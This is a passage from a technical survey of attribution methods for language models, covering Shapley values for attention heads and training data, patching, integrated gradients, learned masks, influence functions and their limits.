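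The experiment selected heads by searching the fitted function. It did not compute Shapley values, although it could have done so from the Fourier formula with no further model calls. If running time grows in proportion to active parameters, the same 5,000 evaluations would take about 15 chip-hours on a model with 50 billion active parameters.

Compute alone doesn't explain why the players came from only three layers. With ProxySPEX's largest budget of 8 × n × log₂(n), including all 1,024 heads would take 81,920 evaluations, or about 39 hours on the same chip. The bigger difficulty may be that a random subset would then lack about half the heads in every layer. If the model can only guess with that many heads missing, most evaluations provide no information about individual heads.

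### Smaller games within and between heads

An attention head compares a query from the current position with the keys of the positions it can attend to, then copies information from the corresponding values. These values are activation vectors, unrelated to the value function. *Circuit Fingerprints* (Saurez, Sengar and Har, 2026) treats the query, key and value as three players.

Players in a coalition use activations from the original prompt, and the rest use activations from a counterfactual prompt. A coalition's worth is how far the head's output points in the direction that separates the right answer from a wrong one. Each head has only eight coalitions, so the program can compute exact Shapley values.

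Computing Shapley scores within an attention head requires rerunning only that head, so covering every head takes about as much work as eight passes through the attention layers. In one standard test, the model has to complete "After Mary and Bob went to the store, Bob gave a bottle to" with "Mary". Heads that write the name into the output got most of their score from the query, while heads that steer other heads away from "Bob" got most of theirs from the key. The largest model tested had 1.3 billion parameters. Because the scores are computed separately for each head, they divide credit within a head and don't capture backup heads that would take over if it failed.

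Another way to shrink the game is to ignore interactions among more than two players. A dividend Δ(T) is the part of a coalition's value that none of its smaller subsets accounts for. A player's Shapley value is the sum of Δ(T) / |T| over all sets T that contain it. Bouchaffra (2026), in *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*, keeps only the terms for single heads and pairs:

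φᵢ ≈ Δ({i}) + ½ × Σ Δ({i, j}).

If only single heads and pairs are counted, a layer of 32 heads needs 528 coalition values instead of 4.3 billion. This approximation is exact if there are no interactions among three or more heads. In the clinic example, the dividend of all three sentences together is −0.6. Leaving it out gives sentences A, B and C scores of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, which add up to 1.4 instead of 0.8.

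Bouchaffra applied the formula to models of up to 1.1 billion parameters, but the results provide little evidence of what heads contribute to an answer. The value of a coalition is the entropy, or unpredictability, of where its heads attend, and is calculated without using the model's output. The pair term also has the opposite sign from the one the paper's general formula implies, so a head's score rises when it duplicates other heads.

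The omitted terms were also substantial. In the first layer of GPT-2, pair dividends ranged from about 5.4 to 6.2, and one reported triple dividend was −5.4. Each of the layer's 12 heads belongs to 11 pairs and 55 triples, so if the other triples are similar in size, the omitted triple terms are about three times as large in total as the pair terms. Removing the lowest-scoring 20% of heads raised perplexity from 28.4 to 33.4, compared with about 38 for random removal. Random removal sometimes did better when fewer than about 12% of the heads were removed.

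### Patching and its gradient estimate

Most work on the internals of language models uses leave-one-out scores or estimates of them. Let b be the original prompt, s the counterfactual, and hᵢ the output of component i. Let f measure the behaviour of interest, for example the difference between the model's scores for the right and wrong next token. Patching one component at a time gives

patching scoreᵢ = f(b) − f(b with hᵢ(b) replaced by hᵢ(s)).

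Removing components one at a time takes one forward pass per component for each prompt, plus one pass with the model intact. As with any leave-one-out score, two heads that supply the same information both score zero, because when one is removed the other still supplies it.

Attribution patching estimates all of these scores at once from a gradient:

attribution scoreᵢ = (hᵢ(b) − hᵢ(s)) × ∂f/∂hᵢ, with the gradient taken at b.

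The gradient measures how fast f changes when hᵢ changes slightly. Multiplying it by the full change in hᵢ predicts the effect of the patch as if f were a straight line. A single backward pass computes the gradients for every component, so the number of passes is the same for ten heads or 72 million neurons. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) note in *Matryoshka Attribution* that this is the older input-times-gradient formula under a new name.

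The straight-line prediction fails when the output has levelled off. Suppose f = min(1, 2x), where x is 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the counterfactual. Patching lowers f from 1 to 0, but the slope at x = 1 is zero, so attribution patching gives the component no credit. A head's attention can level off in much the same way when almost all of it is already on one word. Saurez and colleagues identify both this saturation and layer normalisation, which rescales activations according to their combined size, as problems for gradient methods.

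### Integrated gradients and the Aumann–Shapley value

Integrated gradients reduces the problem by averaging the gradient over the whole way from the counterfactual to the original:

IGᵢ = (hᵢ(b) − hᵢ(s)) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂hᵢ dt, with the gradient taken at s + t × (b − s).

In the example above, the slope is 2 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the average is 1, the correct effect. In practice, a program approximates the integral by averaging the slope at a few evenly spaced points, each of which takes a forward and a backward pass.

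The formula comes from game theory. In 1974, Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley extended the Shapley value to games with a continuum of players, each too small to matter on its own. To see the connection, suppose that each player can be partly present, with a strength between 0 and 1. Cut every player into m tiny pieces and let all the pieces join in random order:

1. If m is large, then by the time a fraction t of all the pieces has joined, about a fraction t of each player's pieces has joined. All the players are therefore present at a strength close to t.
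2. A piece of player i that joins at this moment raises the player's strength by 1/m. It adds about 1/m times the slope of f with respect to that strength.
3. The piece is equally likely to join at any t between 0 and 1, so its expected contribution is 1/m times the average slope along the way.
4. Player i has m pieces, so it receives the average slope itself. This is the integrated gradient, and in the limit of ever smaller pieces it is the Aumann–Shapley value.

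The ordinary Shapley value uses f only at points where each player is either fully present or fully absent, while integrated gradients also uses the points in between. The two agree when f is linear in each player's strength with the others held fixed, which still allows interactions through products of different players' strengths. They also agree when f is a sum of separate effects, one per player, even if each effect is nonlinear.

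For the clinic example, the function that meets the first condition and has the right value for all eight coalitions is

f(a, b, c) = 0.2a + 0.2b − 0.2ab + 0.6ac + 0.6bc − 0.6abc,

where a, b and c are the strengths of the three sentences. Its gradient gives three familiar scores, depending on where the program takes it:

| Strength of all three sentences | A | B | C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
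| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Leave-one-out scores |
| ½ | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.45 | Banzhaf values |
| Average from 0 to 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | Shapley values |

For a function of this kind, the slope at strength t is the expected marginal contribution when each of the other players is present with probability t. At t = ½ all coalitions are equally likely, as in the Banzhaf value. Averaging over t gives each coalition size the same weight, as in the Shapley value.

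A real network's output curves between these points. Suppose that sentence C at half strength has only a quarter of its full effect, so that c² replaces c in the formula. This change doesn't affect any test that only switches players on and off, so all eight coalition values and the Shapley values stay the same. But integrated gradients now gives 0.15, 0.15 and 0.5.

Another difference arises when the players are in different layers. Suppose one head retrieves a fact and a head in a later layer only passes it on, so the answer needs both. Each head's Shapley value is half the effect. The usual method, which moves the model's input along the line and reads off gradients inside the network, gives each head full credit because the whole effect passes through both. The scores then add up to twice the effect. Getting half each requires varying the strengths of the two heads themselves rather than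 the input.

### Learning which components to keep

A learned mask assigns a strength to every component. Gradient descent adjusts these strengths so that the model keeps its behaviour with as few components as possible. Earlier methods penalised each component kept, which made training unstable, and they needed a new mask for each number of components.

Matryoshka Attribution, the method Arora and colleagues published in September 2026, learns one ranking for all sizes at once. The name refers to Russian nesting dolls, because each smaller set of components sits inside the next. Training works as follows:

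1. Give every component a score of zero.
2. Draw a random budget k between 1 and n − 1, and a random pair of prompts, one original and one counterfactual.
3. Turn the scores into strengths with αᵢ = σ(scoreᵢ + c), where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Choose the constant c so that the strengths add up to k.
4. Run the model on the original prompt, replacing each component's output with αᵢ times what it computes plus (1 − αᵢ) times its output on the counterfactual.
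5. Measure how well the model has kept its original behaviour, and use the gradient to update the scores. Return to step 2.

Step 3 is a soft version of keeping the k highest-scoring components. With scores of 2, 0 and −2, a budget of 1 gives strengths of about 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04, and a budget of 2 gives 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. A hard choice would give strengths of only 0 or 1, leaving gradient descent without a usable gradient for adjusting the scores.

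The first update is closely related to the Aumann–Shapley value. All the scores start at zero, so every component has the same strength t = k/n, which varies between 0 and 1 with the random budget. Arora and colleagues prove that after one step of plain gradient descent, the expected scores are proportional to integrated gradients over these strengths, except that a weight of 6t(1 − t) favours medium strengths and the average is subtracted. For the clinic function, the weighted values before this subtraction are 0.22, 0.22 and 0.42, which lie between the Shapley and Banzhaf values.

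Further training moves the scores away from any such average, because the program takes gradients with some components stronger than others. The final scores only rank the components. Adding the same number to every score leaves the strengths unchanged, so the total is meaningless and an auditor can't read the scores as shares of the credit. The scores also describe a whole set of prompt pairs, such as a task, rather than any one answer.

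### Results on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller and colleagues introduced in 2025, tests rankings of this kind. It keeps the top-ranked components, patches all the others, and measures how much of the original behaviour remains:

recovered share = (f with the top k kept − f with none kept) / (f with all kept − f with none kept).

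The benchmark's term for this is faithfulness, a different quantity from the R² of a proxy model. The final score is the area under the curve of faithfulness against the share of components kept, from 0.1% to 100%. The tasks include arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and completing sentences with the right name. The models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma 2 (2 billion) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion).

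Matryoshka Attribution leads the public ranking with an average score of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. It got this score by ranking the connections between components, which took 5,000 prompt pairs with one backward pass each. Ranking the components themselves took 500 pairs. Training separate masks for a range of sizes took about 50 times as much computation and gave worse results.

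A ranking that reproduced the full model's behaviour at every size would score about 1. A score of 5.6 means that, averaged over sizes, the remaining components favour the right answer over the wrong one by more than five times as much as the full model does. This can happen when the patched components would have favoured the wrong answer. A score nearly three times its rival's therefore doesn't mean that the method describes the model nearly three times as accurately. The area also depends mostly on large sets, since half of it comes from sets with more than half of the components.

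For these reasons, Arora and colleagues added a second measure, which counts how often the reduced model prefers the right answer and gives more weight to small sets. By this measure, Matryoshka Attribution beat integrated gradients for some types of component and was close behind for others. Integrated gradients is therefore nearly as good at finding a small set that preserves the answer.

Both methods scale much better than one-at-a-time patching. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 1,000-token prompts, a forward pass takes about a quarter of a second and a backward pass twice as long:

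| Method | Passes | 7,808 heads | 72 million neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching | 1 forward per component | 33 chip-minutes | 7 chip-months |
| Attribution patching | 2 forward, 1 backward | 1 chip-second | 1 chip-second |
| Integrated gradients, 30 points | about 30 of each | 23 chip-seconds | 23 chip-seconds |
| Matryoshka Attribution, 5,000 pairs | 2 forward, 1 backward per pair | 1.4 chip-hours | 1.4 chip-hours |

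The methods in the first three rows explain one prompt, and the one in the last row ranks components for a whole task. The gradient methods also need access to the weights and enough memory to store activations for the backward pass. On Llama 3.1, 5,000 pairs were enough to rank about 459,000 neurons, with a separate score at each token. That is far more players than in any of the Shapley studies, but it is unknown whether 5,000 pairs would be enough for 72 million neurons.

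Developers can also apply the method to weights. If a developer has two versions of a model, for example before and after fine-tuning, the program can mix their weights instead of activations. The players are then the differences between the versions, and the scores rank these differences by how much each contributes to a change in behaviour. Arora and colleagues tested this on Llama models with up to 8 billion parameters.

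### Where gradients fail

How well a gradient works as a substitute depends on the component. Arora and colleagues compared the rankings that different methods produced on the benchmark. Even the weaker gradient methods mostly agreed with Matryoshka Attribution about attention heads, but they disagreed with it about the feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately between the attention layers. One-at-a-time patching, gradients averaged along the path and learned masks gave similar rankings for both kinds of component.

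An auditor who wants scores for a task can average along the line with only one backward pass per prompt pair. A variant called expected gradients picks one random point on the line for each pair. Over many pairs, this gives the same result on average as integrated gradients.

These comparisons show that gradients can find components that preserve a behaviour, in models with up to 8 billion parameters. None of them included sampled Shapley values, so they don't establish that gradient scores are close to the components' Shapley values. The examples with curved effects and successive layers show that the two can differ.

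An auditor can check a gradient ranking by patching components in the model. Patching the 100 highest-ranked components one at a time takes 100 forward passes, or 25 chip-seconds at the speed above, and shows whether the gradient overestimated any of them. The auditor can then keep those 100 and patch everything else at once, which takes one more pass. If the answer changes, the top 100 are missing something it depends on. This test also catches redundant components that patching one at a time would miss.

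## Attributing behaviour to training data

Training determines what a network's components do, so an auditor may also ask which training examples are responsible for a behaviour. The players are then the training examples, and each model call is replaced by training a model on one coalition and measuring how well the model performs.

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model with 50 billion active parameters on 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each. At the speed assumed earlier, one run on all the examples takes about 2 chip-hours. Evaluating a single random order of the examples takes 10,000 runs, on half the data on average, or 1.2 chip-years in total. For pre-training, dividing the credit for DeepSeek-V4-Pro among just ten large sources of text would take 1,024 runs and about 390,000 chip-years.

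### Data Shapley

Ghorbani and Zou introduced Data Shapley in 2019, a year before their work on neurons. Data Shapley uses truncated permutation sampling and retrains the model after each added example.

*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) reports that retraining has limited Data Shapley to very small models. Five years after Data Shapley was introduced, *Helpful or Harmful Data?* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) could still use it as a reference only for BERT, an early language model with at most a few hundred million parameters, fine-tuned on no more than 1,000 examples.

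Randomness in training also makes attribution difficult. Training starts from random weights and processes the data in random order, so two runs on the same coalition give different values. Averaging over many runs reduces this noise, but the scores then measure what an example contributes to a typical model, and an auditor usually wants to know about the one the developer released. Some methods compute the values on a simpler model instead, such as a nearest-neighbour classifier. Wang, Mittal and colleagues object that such scores explain a different learning process.

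### In-Run Data Shapley

Wang, Mittal and colleagues avoid retraining by dividing the credit for each training step separately. At each step, the model computes a gradient for every example in a small batch and moves its weights by the sum of these gradients times the learning rate η. Their method, In-Run Data Shapley, works as follows:

1. Choose a validation text that represents the behaviour of interest.
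2. At each step, define a game whose players are the examples in the batch. The value of a coalition is how much the loss on the validation text would fall if only the coalition's gradients updated the weights.
3. Approximate this value with a Taylor series, which is accurate because a single step changes the weights very little.
4. Calculate the Shapley values of the approximation from a formula.
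5. Add up each example's values over all the steps. By additivity, the totals are the Shapley values of the sum of all the small games. An example outside the batch is a null player at that step and gets zero.

Let g be the gradient of a training example, g_val the gradient of the validation text, H the matrix of second derivatives of the validation loss, and G the sum of all the gradients in the batch. The example's Shapley value for the step is approximately

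η × (g_val · g) − ½ × η² × (gᵀ H G).

The first term measures whether the example pushes the weights in a direction that helps with the validation text. The second accounts for interactions between pairs of examples and splits each interaction equally between the two.

In a simple example, a model has a single weight w = 1, a validation loss of w²/2 and a learning rate of 0.1. The batch contains two copies of the validation text, each with a gradient of 1. One copy alone would lower the loss from 0.5 to 0.405, and both together lower it to 0.32, so each has a Shapley value of 0.09. The formula's first term alone gives 0.1 for each copy, and its two terms together give exactly 0.09. On GPT-2, the relative error in the value of a training step was generally below 10% with the first term and below 4% with both terms.

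The formula needs a dot product between two gradients for every example, and each gradient has as many entries as the model has weights. The program can compute these dot products without forming the full gradients. In a linear layer, the gradient for one token is the product of two vectors: the layer's input a and the gradient b of the loss with respect to its output. The dot product of two such gradients is (a₁ · a₂) × (b₁ · b₂). For a layer with 8,192 inputs and outputs, this replaces 67 million multiplications with about 16,000. Texts longer than one token need a sum over all pairs of tokens, which still takes less memory than the full gradients up to about 5,800 tokens in a layer of this size. Ordinary training already computes the vectors, so one backward pass is enough for the whole batch.

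With the first term only, training was almost as fast as usual. With both terms, it took about twice as long. The largest model was GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters and took about four days to train on one chip. In one experiment on 10 billion tokens of web text, books and papers, about 16% of the texts had negative scores. A model trained without them reached the same test loss in around 25% fewer steps.

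### A different question from retraining

Data Shapley estimates how well models would perform if they had never seen certain examples. In-Run Data Shapley instead measures how much each example lowered the loss during the actual training run. Leaving an example out of the first step would have changed all later weights, but In-Run Data Shapley holds those weights fixed.

The difference matters for duplicates. Suppose the two copies in the one-weight model arrive in successive steps instead of the same batch. The first lowers the loss by 0.095. The second lowers it by only 0.077, because the gradient is smaller by then. Retraining on every subset would give each copy 0.086, because the copies are interchangeable. In-Run Data Shapley therefore tends to give more credit to whichever source the model trained on first.

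The developer also has to choose the validation text before training starts. If an auditor asks about an answer after the model is released, someone has to go through the training data again with saved copies of the weights. Calculating a gradient for every example takes about as much compute as training did. Using only a few saved copies makes the scores less accurate.

The formula also assumes plain gradient descent, but developers train most modern models with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's update according to past gradients. In *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the scores with the measured effects of single Adam steps. The correlation was 0.84 for the original formula and above 0.99 for a version they adapted to Adam. With the adapted version, GPT-2 Small trained at 95% of normal speed. When they estimated Data Shapley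 by retraining with each optimiser, the two sets of values had a correlation of only 0.06. Some of that disagreement may be noise, but it suggests that an example's value depends on how the developer trains the model as well as on the data.

### FreeShap

For fine-tuning, Wang, Lin and colleagues replace the training run with a calculation that takes much less compute. Fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights only slightly, so its outputs change almost linearly with the weights. Under that approximation, the fine-tuned model's prediction for an input x depends only on how similar x is to each training example:

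prediction = K(x, S) × K(S, S)⁻¹ × Y.

Here S is the coalition, Y holds the labels of its examples, and K is the neural tangent kernel, a matrix of similarities between examples, computed as dot products of output gradients at the original weights. The paper's method, FreeShap, computes K once for all pairs of examples. The kernel for any coalition is then a submatrix of the full one, so permutation sampling needs no further training or calls to the language model.

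On BERT with 500 training examples, FreeShap's scores had correlations of 0.57 to 0.84 with those from retraining. An older shortcut, which cuts each training run to a single pass over the data, had correlations of 0.28 to 0.68. FreeShap is limited by the number of examples as well as the size of the model, since K has at least a trillion entries for a million examples. It also covers only classification, and Wang, Lin and colleagues say that extending it to generated text is difficult because each token depends on the ones before it.

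They used FreeShap to test whether scores are robust, meaning that an example keeps the same sign (helpful or harmful) when the rest of the training data changes. They placed each of 50 examples in five different training sets and counted how many changed sign at least once:

| Dataset | Leave-one-out, 500 examples | Shapley, 500 | Leave-one-out, 2,000 | Shapley, 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 86% | 30% | 90% | 46% |
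| MR (film reviews) | 98% | 18% | 100% | 44% |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 96% | 28% | 90% | 48% |
| RTE (inference) | 86% | 56% | 78% | 66% |

If the signs were random, 94% of examples would change sign at least once, so the leave-one-out scores were hardly better than chance. Leave-one-out measures an example's effect only when all the others are present, which is usually when that effect is smallest. The Shapley value also includes the example's larger effects in small training sets. Leave-one-out was more robust only on SST-2 with 1,000 examples, where 38% of examples changed sign, compared with 50% for Shapley values. But Shapley values also became less robust between 500 and 2,000 examples on all four datasets, so they may be even less robust for training sets of millions.

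### How small the scores become

In *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation*, Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2026) calculate how fast the score of one fixed data source shrinks as they add more sources drawn at random from the same population. A source can be a single example or a whole dataset.

Their result follows from a simple observation. If a model's performance depends smoothly on the average features of its training data, an example that joins k others shifts that average by about 1/k. The Shapley value gives every coalition size the same weight, so with I examples it is approximately

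c × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(I − 1)) / I ≈ c × (log I) / I,

where c measures how far the example differs from the population in a direction that affects performance. For c = 1, the score is about 0.0075 with 1,000 examples and 0.000014 with a million. By the same reasoning, a leave-one-out score is about c/I, so the Shapley value is 7 times larger in the first case and 14 times larger in the second. This fits the finding that its signs are more robust.

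An estimator therefore has to keep its error well below (log I)/I. Tamine and colleagues prove this for several:

- Permutation sampling is accurate enough if the number of orders is much larger than I²/(log I)². For 1,000 examples, that means far more than 21,000 orders.
- Group testing, which infers the scores from the values of sampled coalitions, is accurate enough if its budget keeps the total error well below (log I)/I.
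- Stratified sampling and DU-Shapley, a faster approximation for valuing whole datasets, qualify because they estimate a contribution at every coalition size, as the formula does.

The condition for permutation sampling describes the worst case. In a simulation with up to 3,500 sources, the sampling error fell faster than the theory predicted, because an example's effect on a large coalition is small and varies little. If this variance falls as 1/I, the number of orders only has to be much larger than I/(log I)².

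The formula's relative error shrinks slowly, as 1/log I. The proof assumes that performance is a smooth function of average features, and Tamine and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out complex training procedures. The randomness of training is another obstacle for large neural networks. With a million examples, the effect of one example can easily be smaller than the difference between two training runs on identical data.

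### Restricting the game to relevant examples

Most training examples may have nothing to do with a given prediction. For each test input, *Local Shapley* computes Shapley values over only a support set of training examples that can affect the prediction, such as the nearest neighbours in a nearest-neighbour classifier or the examples that share a leaf in a decision tree. If no other example can affect the prediction, these values exactly match those computed over the full training set. With 20 relevant examples out of a million, the number of possible subsets falls from 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ to about a million. The algorithm also trains on each distinct subset only once and reuses the result for every test input that needs it.

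If the ignored examples matter a little, the error in another example's score is at most half the sum of their effects on that example's marginal contribution. The sum is halved because each ignored example comes before the scored one in only half of all orders.

The paper's experiments cover nearest-neighbour classifiers, support vector machines, decision trees and graph networks. In a language model, every training example changes weights that the model uses for every answer, so there is no obvious support set. Small effects can also add up. If each of a million ignored examples changes a marginal contribution by 0.00000001, the bound is 0.005, hundreds of times larger than the 0.000014 in the example above. *Local Shapley* acknowledges that networks with densely connected parameters may not have the locality its method needs.

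### Influence functions at larger scale

Influence functions, which Koh and Liang applied to neural networks in 2017, estimate leave-one-out scores without retraining:

influence = g_testᵀ × H⁻¹ × g_train.

The two gradients come from the finished model, and H is now the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Multiplying by its inverse reduces the effect in directions where changing the weights would sharply increase the loss on the rest of the training data.

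Once the program has stored a gradient for every training example, it can reuse them for any later question, but the gradients are very large. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) puts one example's gradient at 16 gigabytes for a model with 8 billion parameters. Most methods therefore project the gradients onto far fewer dimensions. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) compresses each layer's projected gradient further, into the product of two short vectors. In one test with 1,000 queries and 233,000 training examples, an earlier method took 211 seconds, 96% of it spent loading gradients, while LoRIF took 7 seconds. *Follow the Gradient* (2026), which uses a version of LoRIF to trace a loss of safety back to training documents, stores 64 numbers per layer instead of 1,024.

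The largest models in each line of work compare as follows:

| Method | Type of score | Largest model | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-Run Data Shapley | Shapley, one step at a time | GPT-2 Small, 124 million parameters | Pre-training text |
| FreeShap | Shapley, with a kernel in place of training | Llama 2, 13 billion | Fine-tuning examples for classification |
| LoRIF | Influence | Apertus, 70 billion | 3.8 million fine-tuning examples |
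| dattri-LLM | Influence and gradient dot products | Qwen, 110 billion | 512 sequences, to test speed |

FreeShap has been applied to a model with 13 billion parameters, which appears to be the largest in any published Shapley-type attribution of training data. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (2026) describes its test on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 as matching the largest scale in work on efficient Data Shapley, but this description does not account for FreeShap.

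Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) obtained the 110-billion-parameter result in *dattri-LLM* using four chips. The result shows that the computation is possible, but they checked accuracy only on models with up to 7 billion parameters. For that check, they repeated the training run without each of 50 training sequences in turn and compared the actual changes in loss with the predicted ones. On GPT-2, the best method reached a rank correlation of 0.845.

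The two families differ partly in name. With only its first term, In-Run Data Shapley sums gradient dot products over the training run, so gradient dot products at 110 billion parameters are close to a one-step version of it. This first-term approximation assumes that the effects of examples in a batch are additive, which makes their Shapley and leave-one-out scores identical. Only the second term, which takes twice the training time, represents any interaction between examples.

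Influence functions are practical for fine-tuning data, even on a very large model. Computing gradients for 3.8 million examples of 1,000 tokens each would take about 33 chip-days for a model with 50 billion active parameters. Computing them for all of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pre-training text would take about 770 chip-years, as much as pre-training the model again.

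## Whether Shapley values explain better than cheaper scores

Gradient methods and influence functions have scaled to much larger models than Shapley values have. An auditor who uses them instead loses something only if the Shapley value is the better measure.

### The case for averaging over coalitions

The first argument for Shapley values is that they satisfy a set of axioms. One of these, efficiency, makes the scores add up to a fixed total, which leave-one-out scores lack. The total gives a definite meaning to the claim that sentence C accounts for half of the rise in probability, and it puts a single sentence and a ten-page document on the same scale. But a fair division of the total doesn't necessarily describe what the model would do after any particular change.

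The second argument concerns redundancy. Leave-one-out gives no credit to a fact that appears twice, as in the clinic example, but it is less clear how often this matters in practice. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, had language models such as GPT-5-mini answer survey questions as people with given profiles. When they withheld the most influential attribute, the second-ranked one became the most influential for 13 of 15 questions, but that could happen even if every attribute had a separate effect. A better test was to withhold the three dominant attributes at once, after which the remaining ones recovered only 14–19% of the lost contribution. Redundancy was therefore real but partial, and removal tests would have understated the influence of these attributes without reducing it to zero.

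Some removal tests favour Shapley values. *SkillShapley* (2026) divides an AI agent's written instructions into steps and computes exact Shapley values for them on three tasks. Performance fell faster when steps were removed in order of Shapley value than when they were ranked by leave-one-out or by testing each step alone. Tests like this remove several steps together, so they favour methods that detect redundancy. Leave-one-out is, by definition, an exact measure of what happens when only one step is missing.

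### An impossibility theorem and its limits

A more basic objection comes from Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their theorem concerns local questions, such as whether a small increase in one feature would raise the model's output. It covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. Complete means that the scores add up to the difference between the output and the average output on the baseline. Linear means that if the model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP, the standard application of Shapley values to model inputs, has both properties, and so does integrated gradients. The theorem has three further conditions:

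- The feature can take a continuous range of values around the input. Bilodeau and colleagues say the proof also extends to discrete features with more than a few values.
- The baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood that the question is about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any local behaviour of interest with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

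If an auditor uses only the feature's score to decide which of two local behaviours a model has, then by the theorem, the auditor's worst-case rates of correct decisions across models for the two behaviours add up to at most 1, the same total a coin flip achieves.

A loan model with one feature, income, shows how a feature can get the same score in two models even when a small increase in it has opposite effects. The applicant earns 50,000 and the baseline is an income of zero, so completeness fixes the score at f(50,000) − f(0), where f is the approval probability. In one model, the probability rises steadily from 0.2 at zero to 0.6 at 50,000 and keeps rising. In another, it rises from 0.2 at zero to 0.7 at 40,000, then falls to 0.6 at 50,000 and keeps falling. Income scores 0.4 in both models, although earning slightly more helps in the first and hurts in the second. Changing f(0) would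 also change the score, even if the model behaved the same near 50,000. The example works with many features too, because a model can ignore all but one.

The theorem describes the worst case, and trained models might be more regular. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested small neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as random guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients were sometimes much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images.

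The condition about a continuous range fails for a prompt, because a sentence is usually either present or absent. With only one such player, completeness makes its score equal to the effect of removing it. With several players, a similar ambiguity returns. The clinic example has Shapley values of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4, but so does an additive game in which the three sentences contribute those amounts separately. An auditor can't distinguish the two games from the Shapley values alone, even though removing sentence A lowers the probability by 0.2 in the additive game and by nothing in the clinic example.

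*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) points out that, with d features, SHAP gives only d equations in 2ᵈ − 1 unknown average outputs. The paper calls an explanation informative if the set of models that could have produced it is less able to fit random labels than the full set of models under consideration. By this standard, SHAP is informative for decision trees of limited depth but not for trees of unlimited depth, so a developer could help by disclosing how simple or stable the model is. The standard is strict, since SHAP also fails it for sums of one-feature functions built from deep trees, where it recovers each feature's contribution to an output exactly but may reveal nothing about the model's other outputs.

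The continuity condition holds for a network's internal activations. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares SHAP scores for 116 sparse-autoencoder features with the effects of steering (changing a feature's strength while the model runs). The scores correlated with the size of the effects at 0.26 to 0.28 but did not correlate significantly with their direction. The weights of a simple linear classifier predicted the direction better, with a correlation of 0.41.

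The theorem also covers integrated gradients, so none of this favours them. It doesn't cover leave-one-out scores or plain gradients, which aren't complete, or methods trained directly on the task, though all of these can still give wrong answers. Arora and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't apply to Matryoshka Attribution, both because it learns only a ranking, so its scores have no required total, and because it optimises a loss that the user chooses to match the question. Bilodeau and colleagues themselves recommend methods that optimise the task directly.

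The most reliable alternative is to test the model directly. Bilodeau and colleagues give a formula for detecting whether an output responds to a feature, assuming a limit on how fast the output can change. If the output can change no faster than the feature, five random evaluations have a 92% chance of detecting a response of 0.01 when the feature varies within a range of 0.05. For ten features that vary together, the same chance of detection requires roughly 20,000 evaluations.

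### Why SHAP can predict worse than a constant

The tests of SPEX seem to count against Shapley values in a different way. Kang and colleagues added up each method's scores to predict the model's output on randomly masked prompts. LIME, which fits a LASSO regression to masked prompts, did much better than SHAP:

| Task | Players | SHAP, R² | LIME, R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 8–15 words | 0.62 | 0.83 |
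| Film reviews | 64–127 words | −1.17 | 0.66 |
| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | −17.31 | 0.59 |
| HotpotQA | 8–15 sentences | −1.09 | 0.38 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 sentences | −0.31 | 0.53 |

An R² below 0 means that predicting the average output for every masked prompt would have been more accurate. Butler and colleagues cite these results as their reason for using LASSO instead of SHAP as the additive baseline for ProxySPEX.

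The test favours LASSO because it draws masks uniformly, so nearly every mask keeps about half the players. With 100 players, the regression that defines Shapley values gives only 12% of its total weight to coalitions of 35 to 65 players.

The Shapley prediction also has to match the outputs for the empty and the full prompt exactly. In a uniform mask each player is present half the time, so the average prediction is always the midpoint between those two outputs. If the true average over the masks differs from the midpoint by b, and the outputs have standard deviation σ, then

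R² ≤ 1 − b²/σ².

R² is therefore negative whenever b is larger than σ, even if the Shapley values are exact. LASSO avoids this problem because it fits its own starting value.

Suppose ten sentences state the same fact, any one of them raises the value by 1, and an eleventh sentence adds another 0.5. The Shapley values are 0.1 for each copy and 0.5 for the eleventh sentence. A random half of the prompt almost always contains a copy, so the fact almost always contributes 1, but the Shapley values of the included copies add up to only 0.5 on average. Over such random halves, the Shapley predictions have an R² of −3.3, while the best additive model reaches 0.98. Adding the right constant to every Shapley prediction would raise the R² to 0.61.

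Yet the additive model with an R² of 0.98 gives each copy a score of only 0.002. It predicts half-empty prompts well because the fact is almost never missing from them. An auditor who wants to know where the AI model got the fact would learn more from the Shapley values. *MASS* (2026) notes that the linear regression is only a way to compute Shapley values and doesn't assume that the game is additive. Poor predictions therefore don't show that the values are wrong.

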